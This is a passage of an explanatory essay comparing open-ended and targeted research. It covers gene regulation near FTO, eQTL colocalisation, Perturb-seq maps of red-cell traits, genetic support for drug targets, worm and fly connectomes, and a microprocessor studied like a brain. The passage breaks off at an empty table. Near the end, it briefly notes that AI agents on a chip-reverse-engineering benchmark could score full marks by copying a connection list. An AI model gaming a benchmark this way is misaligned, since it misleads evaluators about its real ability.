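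The region may also contain more than one causal variant. Sobreira and colleagues tested 87 variants there and confirmed that four changed the activity of an enhancer in fat-cell precursors, and that two of those four also did so in neurons. People usually inherit the four risk forms together, and all four increase activity, so their effects may add up.

When the team deleted the region in mice, *Irx3* and *Irx5* became less active in fat-cell precursors and in the hypothalamus of embryos, but not in mature fat cells or the adult hypothalamus. In the hypothalamus, the deletion also reduced the activity of another neighbouring gene, *Rpgrip1l*, and the team could not rule out a role for that gene or for *FTO* itself.

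Researchers have also disagreed about what *IRX3* does in fat cells. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports that the gene promotes energy burning, the opposite of what Claussnitzer and colleagues found in 2015. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles*, published in 2023, supports the 2015 finding, because beige cells with the risk form produced less heat.

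The case for *IRX3* and *IRX5* is much stronger than the case for *FTO* ever was, because it includes evidence that the human variants change the activity of these genes. It is still unclear which tissue matters most. The region was also comparatively easy to study, because the variant is common and has a large effect by GWAS standards, and the enhancer behaves almost like a switch.

### The missing link to gene activity

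Researchers cannot do this much work on every region, so they have looked for a shortcut. Large public projects have measured gene activity in many human tissues. Geneticists call a variant associated with a gene's activity an **eQTL**. If a variant that raises cholesterol also changes the activity of a nearby gene in the liver, that gene is an obvious candidate. Correlated variants can create a false match, so researchers then use a test called colocalisation to check whether the same variant is likely to explain both associations. In earlier studies, only 5 to 40% of GWAS hits passed this test.

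A failed test was hard to interpret, because nobody knew the right gene for most hits. Connally and colleagues, in *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function*, therefore started with genes they already had good reason to think were involved. They listed 220 gene-trait pairs in which variants that alter the gene's protein affect the trait or cause a severe inherited form of it. The seven traits were height, two kinds of cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, breast cancer and two inflammatory bowel diseases.

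Of the 220 genes, 147 were within a million letters of a GWAS hit for the same trait, compared with about 43 expected by chance. This suggests that roughly 100 of the 147 were near a hit because common variants there act on the gene. Of the 147, 134 also had an eQTL in a relevant tissue. Yet three colocalisation methods together matched the GWAS signal to the eQTL signal for only 18 genes, which Connally and colleagues considered not obviously better than chance.

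Other methods did not help much. One common approach predicts how active people's genes are from their DNA, then tests whether the predicted activity is associated with the trait. It identified only 4 of the 220 genes in relevant tissues. It identified 66 when the team allowed any tissue, but many of the results made little biological sense. For LDL cholesterol, it identified 24 genes in prostate cancer tissue and only 5 in the liver, the organ that removes LDL from the blood.

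The variants did appear to be regulatory. For 37 of the genes, the team could narrow a nearby hit down to at least one probable causal variant. For 25 of these 37, such a variant lay in DNA that seems to control genes in a relevant tissue, but only 5 of the 25 matched a measured effect on the gene's activity.

Connally and colleagues call this gap "missing regulation". They suggest that many variants act only in particular cell types, at certain stages of development or in response to some stimulus, so their effects do not show up in samples of whole adult tissue. The *FTO* region fits this explanation well. They also point to a reverse problem. The LDL receptor gene, *LDLR*, has an eQTL in a relevant tissue and a GWAS hit for LDL nearby, but the two do not match. A full account would have to explain why variants that measurably change the activity of such an important gene seem to have no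 effect on cholesterol.

Some of the tissue samples were small, so weak eQTLs may have been missed. But *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a far larger analysis, which covered 100,526 GWAS and checked its methods against genes with well-established effects. Colocalisation with eQTLs found only 21.8% of the right genes, and 65.1% of the genes it selected were wrong.

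Tsepilov and colleagues got a lower share of wrong genes, 11.5%, with a machine-learning model that combines many kinds of evidence. The model chose the nearest gene 81.2% of the time, and almost half of those choices had no support from a protein-altering variant or from a match with gene activity or protein levels. Its results link *FTO* to 126 diseases, more than almost any other gene. If the experiments on *IRX3* and *IRX5* are right, at least some of those links are to the wrong gene.

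### From regulator to program to trait

Knowing the right gene may still not explain much, especially if most genes affect a trait only by regulating other genes, as in the omnigenic model. Researchers would then need to know how each gene affects the rest. They can measure this with **Perturb-seq**, an open-ended search in which they turn down one gene in each cell and read the activity of all the others. Because they intervene on the genes, they don't have to rely on correlations.

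*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, by Ota, Spence and colleagues, combined such an experiment with human genetic data. It appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in *Nature* that December. The experimental data in the preprint came from another team, which had reduced the activity of 9,867 genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, with a median of 166 cells per gene.

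Ota and colleagues first searched 468 traits for ones that K562 cells could help to explain, meaning those whose associated variants were concentrated in the DNA that K562 cells actively use. Only traits of red blood cells stood out, which makes sense because K562 cells resemble the precursors of red blood cells. The team chose three: the average amount of haemoglobin in a red cell, the variation in red-cell size, and the share of young red cells that are especially immature.

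They estimated each gene's effect on these traits using burden tests on data from 454,787 people in the UK Biobank. Burden tests show whether losing a gene raises or lowers a trait, but many estimates were noisy because variants that disable a gene are rare. They made the estimates more reliable with a statistical model that uses information from similar genes.

They began with one gene, *HBA1*, which encodes part of haemoglobin. People with a disabled copy have much less haemoglobin per red cell. If the approach works, other genes that increase *HBA1* activity should increase haemoglobin, and genes that reduce it should do the opposite. Among the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin, seven had a detectable effect on *HBA1* in the Perturb-seq data, all in the predicted direction. Across all the genes tested, the correlation between effects on *HBA1* and effects on haemoglobin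 had a p-value of 0.0000003.

The team then grouped genes into 60 **programs**, sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Most programs correspond to a recognisable process, such as making haemoglobin or dividing. In simplified form, their model of a regulator's effect is:

$$\gamma_x \approx \sum_{P} w_P\,\beta_{x \to P} + c\,s_x$$

Here $\gamma_x$ is the effect on the trait of disabling gene $x$, $\beta_{x \to P}$ is the change in program $P$ when researchers turn down gene $x$, and $w_P$ is the effect of program $P$ on the trait. The last term adjusts for $s_x$, the strength of natural selection on gene $x$.

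For haemoglobin, the model uses three programs. One makes haemoglobin. The second is active around the time a cell divides, and the third is involved in autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If turning down a gene lowers the first program by 0.6 and raises each of the others by 0.4, the predicted effect is:

$$1 \times (-0.6) + (-0.5) \times 0.4 + (-0.5) \times 0.4 = -1.0$$

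The gene *SUPT5H* promotes haemoglobin production and suppresses autophagy and the cell-division program, so all three effects of losing it reduce haemoglobin. This would explain why it has one of the largest effects of any gene on the trait, and why people with a disabled copy can develop symptoms of thalassaemia, an inherited form of anaemia. Other genes suppress autophagy but promote the cell-division program, so their effects partly cancel. As the model predicts, losing one of these genes lowers haemoglobin much less on average than losing a gene that suppresses both programs.

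The model also helps explain why a gene affects one trait and not another. Most genes that raise haemoglobin per cell reduce the variation in cell size, because autophagy and cell division affect the two traits in opposite directions. *CAD* and *CALR* are exceptions that reduce both traits. In the model, they do so through separate programs, one that makes haemoglobin and one that maintains the supply of precursor cells.

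Unexpectedly, genes that regulate the autophagy program had a strong effect on haemoglobin, but the genes that make up the program had no effect on average. The regulators and members of another cell-division program affected haemoglobin in opposite directions. Ota and colleagues suggest that a program's activity can indicate that a process is under way without being part of the chain of causes. Similarly, a probe can detect information that a language model doesn't use.

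### How much the map explains

The model for haemoglobin correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 43 of 59 genes with large effects, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The team had used the same genes to build the model, so they repeated the analysis leaving out one gene at a time, and the predictions were still clearly better than chance. For genes with strong opposite effects on haemoglobin and cell-size variation, the combined model for the three traits got 14 of 16 right.

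It is easier to predict the direction of an effect than its size. The model with several programs explained much more of the variation in gene effects than any single program did, but genes with large effects were only moderately over-represented in it (odds ratio 1.8). The map is also less informative about common variants. The 200 strongest regulators of *HBA1* were heavily enriched for genes from the burden test (odds ratio 6.3) but much less so for genes near GWAS hits (2.1). The map leaves many of the 634 separate GWAS signals for haemoglobin unexplained.

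The biggest limitation is that the data came from one cell line. K562 cells did little to explain the numbers of other blood cells, such as lymphocytes. They did help with a few distant traits, including body-mass index and levels of the growth hormone IGF-1, perhaps because many kinds of cell share the genes that control growth. Most other diseases will require experiments in the right kind of cell, and some involve several kinds at once. Perturb-seq also measures only gene activity, so it can miss changes in proteins or in how cells function. According to Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Alex Marson, who co-led the study, plans to make similar maps for T cells, immune cells involved in many autoimmune diseases and allergies.

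### Genetic evidence and new drugs

Drug developers can use a genetic association before anyone has worked out its mechanism. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. A pairing counted as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, and 7.3% of pairings met this criterion. Among the pairings that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to end in an approved drug.

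Support from a GWAS at least roughly doubled a drug's chance of success, while support from rare single-gene disorders multiplied it by 3.7. One likely reason is that researchers are surer of the causal gene in single-gene disorders. Among the GWAS results, the advantage also grew with confidence in the gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had likewise found that genetic evidence more than doubled the approval rate when the causal gene was clear.

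The size of the genetic effect made no detectable difference. That seems odd until one separates what the variant does to the gene from what the gene does to the disease:

$$\text{effect of variant on trait} = \text{change in gene activity} \times \text{effect of gene activity on trait}$$

Suppose a common variant lowers a gene's activity by 2% and changes a trait by 0.02 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, a drug that lowers the gene's activity by 50% would change the trait by 0.5 standard deviations, 25 times as much. Minikel and colleagues mention *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, as a well-known example. In practice the relationship often isn't linear, so a variant's effect is a poor guide to how well a drug will work.

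These studies looked back at programs that companies had mostly started without genetic evidence. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that this makes it unclear how much companies would gain by using such evidence to choose targets from the outset. King and colleagues, however, found that evidence from single-gene disorders also predicted later successes. Minikel and colleagues lacked consistent data on whether a drug should increase or reduce a gene's activity, which a developer would need to know.

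A higher success rate for supported programs also doesn't mean that most GWAS hits will lead to drugs. Minikel and colleagues checked this for type 2 diabetes. Of 19 genes known from single-gene forms of the disease, 4 were targets of approved drugs. GWAS identified 217 genes before 2020, which included only one further target, and newer studies added 645 genes, which included 2 more.

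## The wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

Neuroscientists completed an open-ended search about twenty years before geneticists began large genome-wide scans. In 1986 they published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with only 302 neurons. The diagram has not been enough to explain the worm's nervous system. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) reports that biologists still have incomplete descriptions of the circuits behind the worm's behaviour and do not know what many of its neurons do.

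To make the map, Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge cut preserved worms into very thin slices and photographed them through an electron microscope. They traced each neuron from slice to slice by hand and recorded about 7,000 synapses in all, which took a decade. By 2021, the methods had improved enough for researchers to map eight worms in two years.

*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) contrasts such maps with the drawings of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who helped to show in the nineteenth century that neurons form directional pathways. Cajal drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome includes every connection, which Jain and Lichtman call "a blessing and a curse". Researchers can look up all of a neuron's inputs and outputs, including those nobody expected, but they can no longer easily pick out the pathway responsible for a particular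 function.

### What the worm's map achieved

Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes a disagreement over whether the worm's map was worth making. At a debate at Columbia University, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon argued that although people had built many elegant experiments on the map, "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed. She told the magazine that the map had helped biologists learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours, and that her group consulted it for every experiment.

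The best example on Bargmann's side is the worm's response to touch. A worm backs away when touched on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie combined the wiring diagram with earlier findings to predict which interneurons, the cells that link sensory neurons to motor neurons, control each movement. He then confirmed his predictions by destroying those cells with a laser. The map narrowed the candidates before he had to choose one, much as linkage did in the search for *PCSK9*.

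Biologists have since used the map to study how worms respond to temperature and chemicals, mate, and lay eggs. It also helped X. Z. Shawn Xu find four neurons that respond to light, which was surprising in an animal that lives in dark soil.

But Movshon's complaint still has merit. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved. Researchers have built many partial simulations, such as the one in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, which covers a core group of neurons involved in crawling forward and backward. But Jain and Lichtman acknowledge that nobody has connected genes, development, wiring and behaviour, as the original project aimed to do.

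The two sides wanted different things from the map. Bargmann's examples all combine the map with experiments on chosen neurons, so they show that an open-ended search can supply good hypotheses for a targeted one. Movshon wanted an explanation of behaviour, and the map alone has not provided one. Emmons told Scientific American that behaviours more complex than a quick reflex depend on networks that researchers cannot interpret just by looking at the connections.

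### What a wiring map leaves out

An image of a synapse shows that one neuron can signal to another, but it does not reliably show whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strong it is. Suppose neuron A affects neuron C directly with a strength of 2, and through neuron B with a strength of 3. With the same wiring diagram, stimulating A raises C's activity by 5 units if both routes are excitatory, but lowers it by 1 if the route through B is inhibitory.

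Researchers can guess whether a connection excites or inhibits from the genes that each neuron uses, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the worm neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule that carries signals.

Neuropeptides can also drift through the surrounding fluid and affect neurons that have no synapse with the sender. This extrasynaptic signalling does not appear in a wiring diagram. In 2023 researchers published a map of possible neuropeptide signals in the worm. In the map, neurons had more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones on average, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*.

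Chemicals called neuromodulators change how neurons behave. Crabs and lobsters have a group of about 30 neurons that controls parts of the stomach. One circuit in this group squeezes the stomach's exit, and another moves a set of internal teeth. Researchers mapped all the connections between these neurons, but Eve Marder and others found that some neuromodulators can make a neuron leave one circuit and join the other by changing how fast it fires, without changing its wiring.

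A map also doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds to its inputs or how its synapses change with experience. Oliver Hobert, who studies the worm, compared a connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can go but not where the traffic is.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons became active under a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when active. Coloured markers let them identify each neuron. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of at most half a second at one neuron in the head and recorded what the others did.

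The team combined data from 113 worms, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They called a pair functionally connected if stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met this standard. The results for many of the others were inconclusive, so the team used a separate test to identify pairs that reliably showed no response.

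Directly wired neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no wired route to them.

A fair comparison had to include indirect routes, so the team simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity, then stimulated each simulated neuron. To compare the predicted responses $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured responses $y_i$, they used a standard score:

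$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that predicted the average response $\bar{y}$ for every pair would score 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it predicted the size of responses less accurately than the average did. The score improved when the team adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their measurements, but it was still poor.

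The simulation's assumptions about how neurons respond could have caused this. To test whether signals outside synapses contributed, the team repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

The neuron RID is a clear example. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. The shortest wired routes to these neurons were two or three steps long and depended on single synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent. The three types of neuron also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. Across the whole head, the team found 53 pairs of neurons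 that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants.

The measurements were also better than the wiring at predicting how neurons' activity would rise and fall together in unstimulated worms. But the experiment had limits. The worms were held still, and the genetic changes had reduced their average crawling speed to about 13% of normal. The same stimulation often produced different responses from one trial to the next. The team stimulated only one neuron at a time, so they could not detect effects that depend on several neurons acting together.

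### Reconciling the map with the measurements

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used the same data to test whether the wiring reveals the worm's larger functional groups, even if it cannot predict individual responses. They used one statistical method to group 188 head neurons by their wiring and, separately, by their responses to stimulation. The wiring gave 20 groups and the responses gave 6, and most of the groups did not match.

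The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. All 20 of its neurons formed one group in the wiring, and 15 belonged to the same group in the signalling data. The pharynx has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, which may be why most of its neurons were grouped together in both datasets. Even so, they exchanged many more signals with other groups than expected from the wiring.

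The neurons with the most connections also differed between the two networks, so a researcher who used the wiring diagram to choose the most influential neurons would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. Part of the mismatch may come from the data, because the signalling network had only 1,151 connections, compared with 3,250 in the wiring, and strict statistical tests probably missed some real ones. But most of the signalling groups contained an unusually large share of sensory neurons, interneurons or motor neurons, so they were not just noise.

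Some of the same researchers then got much better predictions from the wiring. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, they used the map only to decide which neurons could affect each other directly, and learned the strengths from recordings of stimulated worms. In simplified form, the model is:

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t + u_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the stimulation. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, which the model fixes at zero if the worm has no such synapse. Signals can still reach neurons that are not directly connected. After two time steps, the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ is:

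$$(W^2)_{ij} = \sum_k W_{ik} W_{kj}$$

This can be large even if $W_{ij}$ is zero, because the signal can pass through any neuron $k$ that links the two.

The team tested the model on worms not used to fit it. Its predictions matched the responses 92% as well as responses in separate groups of worms matched each other. This score is generous when responses vary a lot. If responses in two groups had a correlation of only 0.5, for instance, a model would need a correlation of 0.46 to score 92%.

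The stronger evidence was that the model did much worse in a control where the team shuffled the wiring but kept the same number of connections. The worm's actual wiring therefore contained useful information about its signals, though nobody could extract it without recordings.

Adding connections that were not in the wiring diagram did not improve the model's predictions, which seems to conflict with the evidence for signalling outside synapses. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that such signals might be a small part of the total but still very important for particular pairs of neurons. Differences between worms could also have hidden some of these signals. For pairs such as those involving RID, the mutant experiments are better evidence than the model because they disrupted the release of neuropeptides directly.

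The model also does not give a simple account of how signals travel. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said that only the model "knows" where its causal relationships come from, and suggested testing it on a part of the worm that biologists already understand well, such as the sensory system. Jain and Lichtman would put less weight on a simple account. They propose judging researchers' understanding of a circuit by whether they can simulate its activity, predict the effects of damaging it and generate realistic new examples of its wiring. Models that pass these tests would be very useful, but researchers might still be unable to explain in words what the circuit does.

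### The fly's brain and a model of its vision

A fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) maps 139,255 neurons from one adult female and the 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and research groups and volunteers corrected the mistakes. In related work, researchers sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types.

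One fly's map is useful for studying others. Where it overlapped with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the number of cells of each type and the strong connections largely matched. Some parts vary more between flies, including the main neurons of a region that flies need for learning about smells.

Researchers can interpret the fly's wiring, like the worm's, in different ways. Some analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily across the brain. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity that the wiring might produce and found mostly small groups of neurons, each with little effect on the other groups. Researchers would need stimulation experiments to settle the question.

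Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to use a circuit's wiring and purpose to work out what its individual neurons do. They used earlier, partial maps of the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision, because the new maps of the whole lobe were not yet available. The lobe consists of many nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye, so the team combined the partial maps into a standard pattern of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns. This gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

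Each simulated neuron follows an equation of this form:

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{rest} + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V_j) + I_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the neuron's voltage, $I_i$ is any input from light, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$, taken from the map. The sign $\sigma_{ij}$ came from data on gene activity. Training found the neuron's response time $\tau_i$, its resting voltage $V_i^{rest}$ and the strength of a single synapse $\alpha_{ij}$. Neurons of the same type shared these values, so the model had only 734 unknown numbers. Without the map, it would have had more than a million.

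The team trained the network to detect motion in video, which biologists already knew this circuit does. A second network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the simulated fly neurons' activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, but the decoder received only the activity at the current moment, so the simulated neurons had to make that comparison.

Training can find different solutions to the same task, so the team trained 50 versions of the model and examined the ten that performed best. They built the models without using any recordings of neural activity, then compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

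Some neurons in the optic lobe respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. They made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response for a cell type called Tm4 in a test with brief flashes.

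The team removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted whether a neuron prefers brighter or dimmer light, so the wiring and the signs were enough for that prediction. These models were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Models trained on the task also did badly when they had only the connections between cell types instead of those between individual neurons.

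The wiring and the task still left some ambiguity. In the real fly, T4c neurons prefer upward motion. Among the 50 models, one group made T4c prefer upward motion, another downward motion, and a third gave it no preference. The average error was 5.297 in the correct group and 5.316 in the reversed group, a difference of less than half a percent. If the answer had been unknown, performance on the task would have been a weak reason to choose between the groups. But a single recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups, and the remaining models would also correctly predict how two of the neurons that feed into T4c respond to light.

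The model may work partly because most neurons in the fly connect to few others. To check this, the team built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The reconstructed activity had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. The correlation for the 80% networks rose above 0.9 when the researchers also had rough estimates of the connection strengths.

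The success also depended on earlier targeted research. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for many years, so the team knew which task to train on and could check the results. For a circuit with an unknown purpose, researchers would need another source of information, and recordings from a few neurons could be one. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a theoretical paper, reports that such recordings were enough to infer the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance when the wiring was known, but not when it was unknown.

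### The fly's compass

Theorists had models of the best-understood circuit in the fly's brain before anyone had mapped it. The models began with rats and mice, which have neurons that each become active when the animal faces a particular direction, even in the dark. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such neurons might behave as if they formed a ring. Neighbours on the ring would excite each other, producing a single "bump" of activity that marked the animal's heading. When the animal turned, other neurons would push the bump around the ring. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) notes that researchers had several such models before they could see the detailed circuit, eventually in flies.

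Researchers found a bump of this kind in E-PG neurons, a group in the centre of the fly's brain. The neurons connect to a doughnut-shaped structure, so the ring is visible in the anatomy. As a fly walks on a floating ball, the bump moves around the doughnut and tracks the fly's heading, even in darkness.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, looked for the neurons that move the bump. They chose P-EN neurons because of their shape. These neurons appear to receive signals from E-PG neurons in one structure and send signals back to the ring, slightly to one side of where the incoming signals originated. The shift is in opposite directions for P-EN neurons from the left and right halves of the brain. If turning left made one half more active, that half would move the bump in one direction, and turning right would move it back.

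Experiments could have disproved this hypothesis. If it was right, each half of the P-EN population should respond to turns in one direction, and it did. In recordings from 12 individual neurons, the firing rate was on average 5.6 spikes per second higher during fast turns in the preferred direction than in the other. P-EN activity should also form its own bump, which should run ahead of the E-PG bump on the ring during a turn. The team recorded both groups at once to check this, and found support for most of their assumptions. They also temporarily blocked the output of the P-EN neurons and showed that E-PG activity depended on it.

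Later, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* mapped the full wiring of this part of the brain. It confirmed that the main cell types connect in a consistent pattern all the way around the ring. The structure that exchanges signals with the ring is a long strip, and its two ends might leave a gap in the circuit. The paper also described two types of neuron that the theory had not required. They connect only at the edges of the network and may close this gap.

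Turner-Evans and colleagues could succeed with a targeted search because the theory specified in unusual detail what to look for. A researcher who expected a ring, a moving bump and a sideways shift could recognise all three and test how they worked together. The theory that depression involves serotonin made no comparably precise prediction. However, researchers already knew what the ring did when they examined its wiring, so this success does not show that they could have discovered the compass from the wiring alone.

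### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Researchers can connect a map of the fly's brain to a realistic simulation of its body and see whether the simulated fly behaves like a real one. In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and published a video in which that brain controlled a virtual body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company had joined a connectome, a model of part of the visual system and a model of the body using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results.

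Two weeks later a group at the University of Washington released a simulated fly that walked realistically but had the brain of a worm. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) modeled the worm's 302 neurons from its connectome and left their connections untrained. The virtual fly had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its legs and body. The team fed a random mixture of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons normally detect. An added network, the motor decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The team used reinforcement learning to train the decoder to imitate the leg movements of real flies.

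The result was highly realistic walking. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total, so the walking could not mean that the model had captured how either animal moves. Brunton and colleagues argue that the worm's network only provided varied activity for the decoder to learn from, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

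This weakens the argument that a model must have the right connectome because it walks. How much a result supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{right wiring})}{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{wrong wiring})}$$

Suppose a model trained this way would walk 95% of the time with the right wiring and 90% of the time with the wrong wiring. Seeing it walk would then multiply the odds that the wiring is right by only 1.06. A positive result from an underpowered gene study is similarly weak evidence.

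The experiment does not show that Eon's model is wrong, and the company has not published enough detail for others to judge it. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model, said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce walking. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

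In the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*, eLife's reviewers welcomed its warning but found gaps in the evidence. One noted that the team had claimed, without testing it, that a random network would do as well. The reviewer asked them to repeat the training with the worm's connections shuffled, or replaced with random ones or some other simple system. Without that test, the study shows that one wrong brain can produce walking, but not that the wiring makes no difference.

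Reviewers also questioned whether the worm's brain was as irrelevant as the team claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the decoder may have used a real ability of the worm's circuits to generate rhythms. If so, the same approach might fail at a task such as navigating by sight. A short stretch of walking may also be easy to imitate, in which case success would prove little even if the model's biology were accurate. One reviewer added that any model with many adjustable parameters can fit simple behaviour, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

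The models of the worm's signals and the fly's vision are more convincing because their makers compared them with altered versions. Shuffled wiring made the worm model much worse, and cruder wiring or random settings made the fly model worse. Both teams also checked their predictions against the activity of individual neurons. A wrong model is less likely to match that activity by accident than to reproduce a familiar movement. Interpretability researchers need similar controls, since probes can appear to work even on language models with random weights.

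The reviewers' hardest question was how Brunton and colleagues would have recognised a bad model if they had not built it to be bad. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors in a sensible way, the walking would have looked the same, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt the model. One reviewer suggested that a meaningful solution might use relatively few neurons, but nobody has tested whether that sign is reliable. Researchers can test both such signs and their methods in general on systems they already understand, as two neuroscientists did with a microprocessor.

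## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether a method has explained a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried their field's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I, and an almost identical version ran Atari's games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny on-off switches.

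The Visual6502 project had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among all the transistors. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and they could alter any of them. Unlike researchers who study the worm, they could not blame any failure of their methods on gaps in the wiring diagram or noisy recordings.

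They also knew what a good explanation would look like. A game is a list of instructions stored in memory. The chip fetches an instruction and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. For example, the chip might add the numbers in two registers, which are small internal stores, then save the result and fetch the next instruction. The part that adds is made of simpler circuits called logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Engineering students learn how each of these levels produces the one above.

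### The wiring map

Jonas and Kording first applied an algorithm that sorts units into types by their connections and the distances between them. In the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, it found several groups of transistors. One group stores information, two others mostly reverse a signal, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the algorithm's groups reflect where these identical transistors sit in the circuit. A neuroscientist might have reported the groups as newly discovered cell types. The groups did correspond to real roles, but Jonas and Kording could name those roles only because they already knew them. The groups also do not show how the transistors work together to add two numbers.

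The simulation still depended on the wiring. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so someone with the wiring can reproduce everything the chip does without understanding it. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out what unfamiliar chips do. An agent asked for an equivalent design could get full marks by copying the list of connections, so most of the tasks ask for something the list does not contain, such as tests that expose planted faults.

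Jain and Lichtman propose judging understanding of a brain circuit partly by whether someone can simulate it and predict the effects of damage. This test has the same weakness, because a copied list of the chip's connections would be enough to do both perfectly.

### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on, to find out which ones each game needed. Each time, they tried to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and counted a game as stopped if the system failed to draw the first frame.

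| Games stopped by disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
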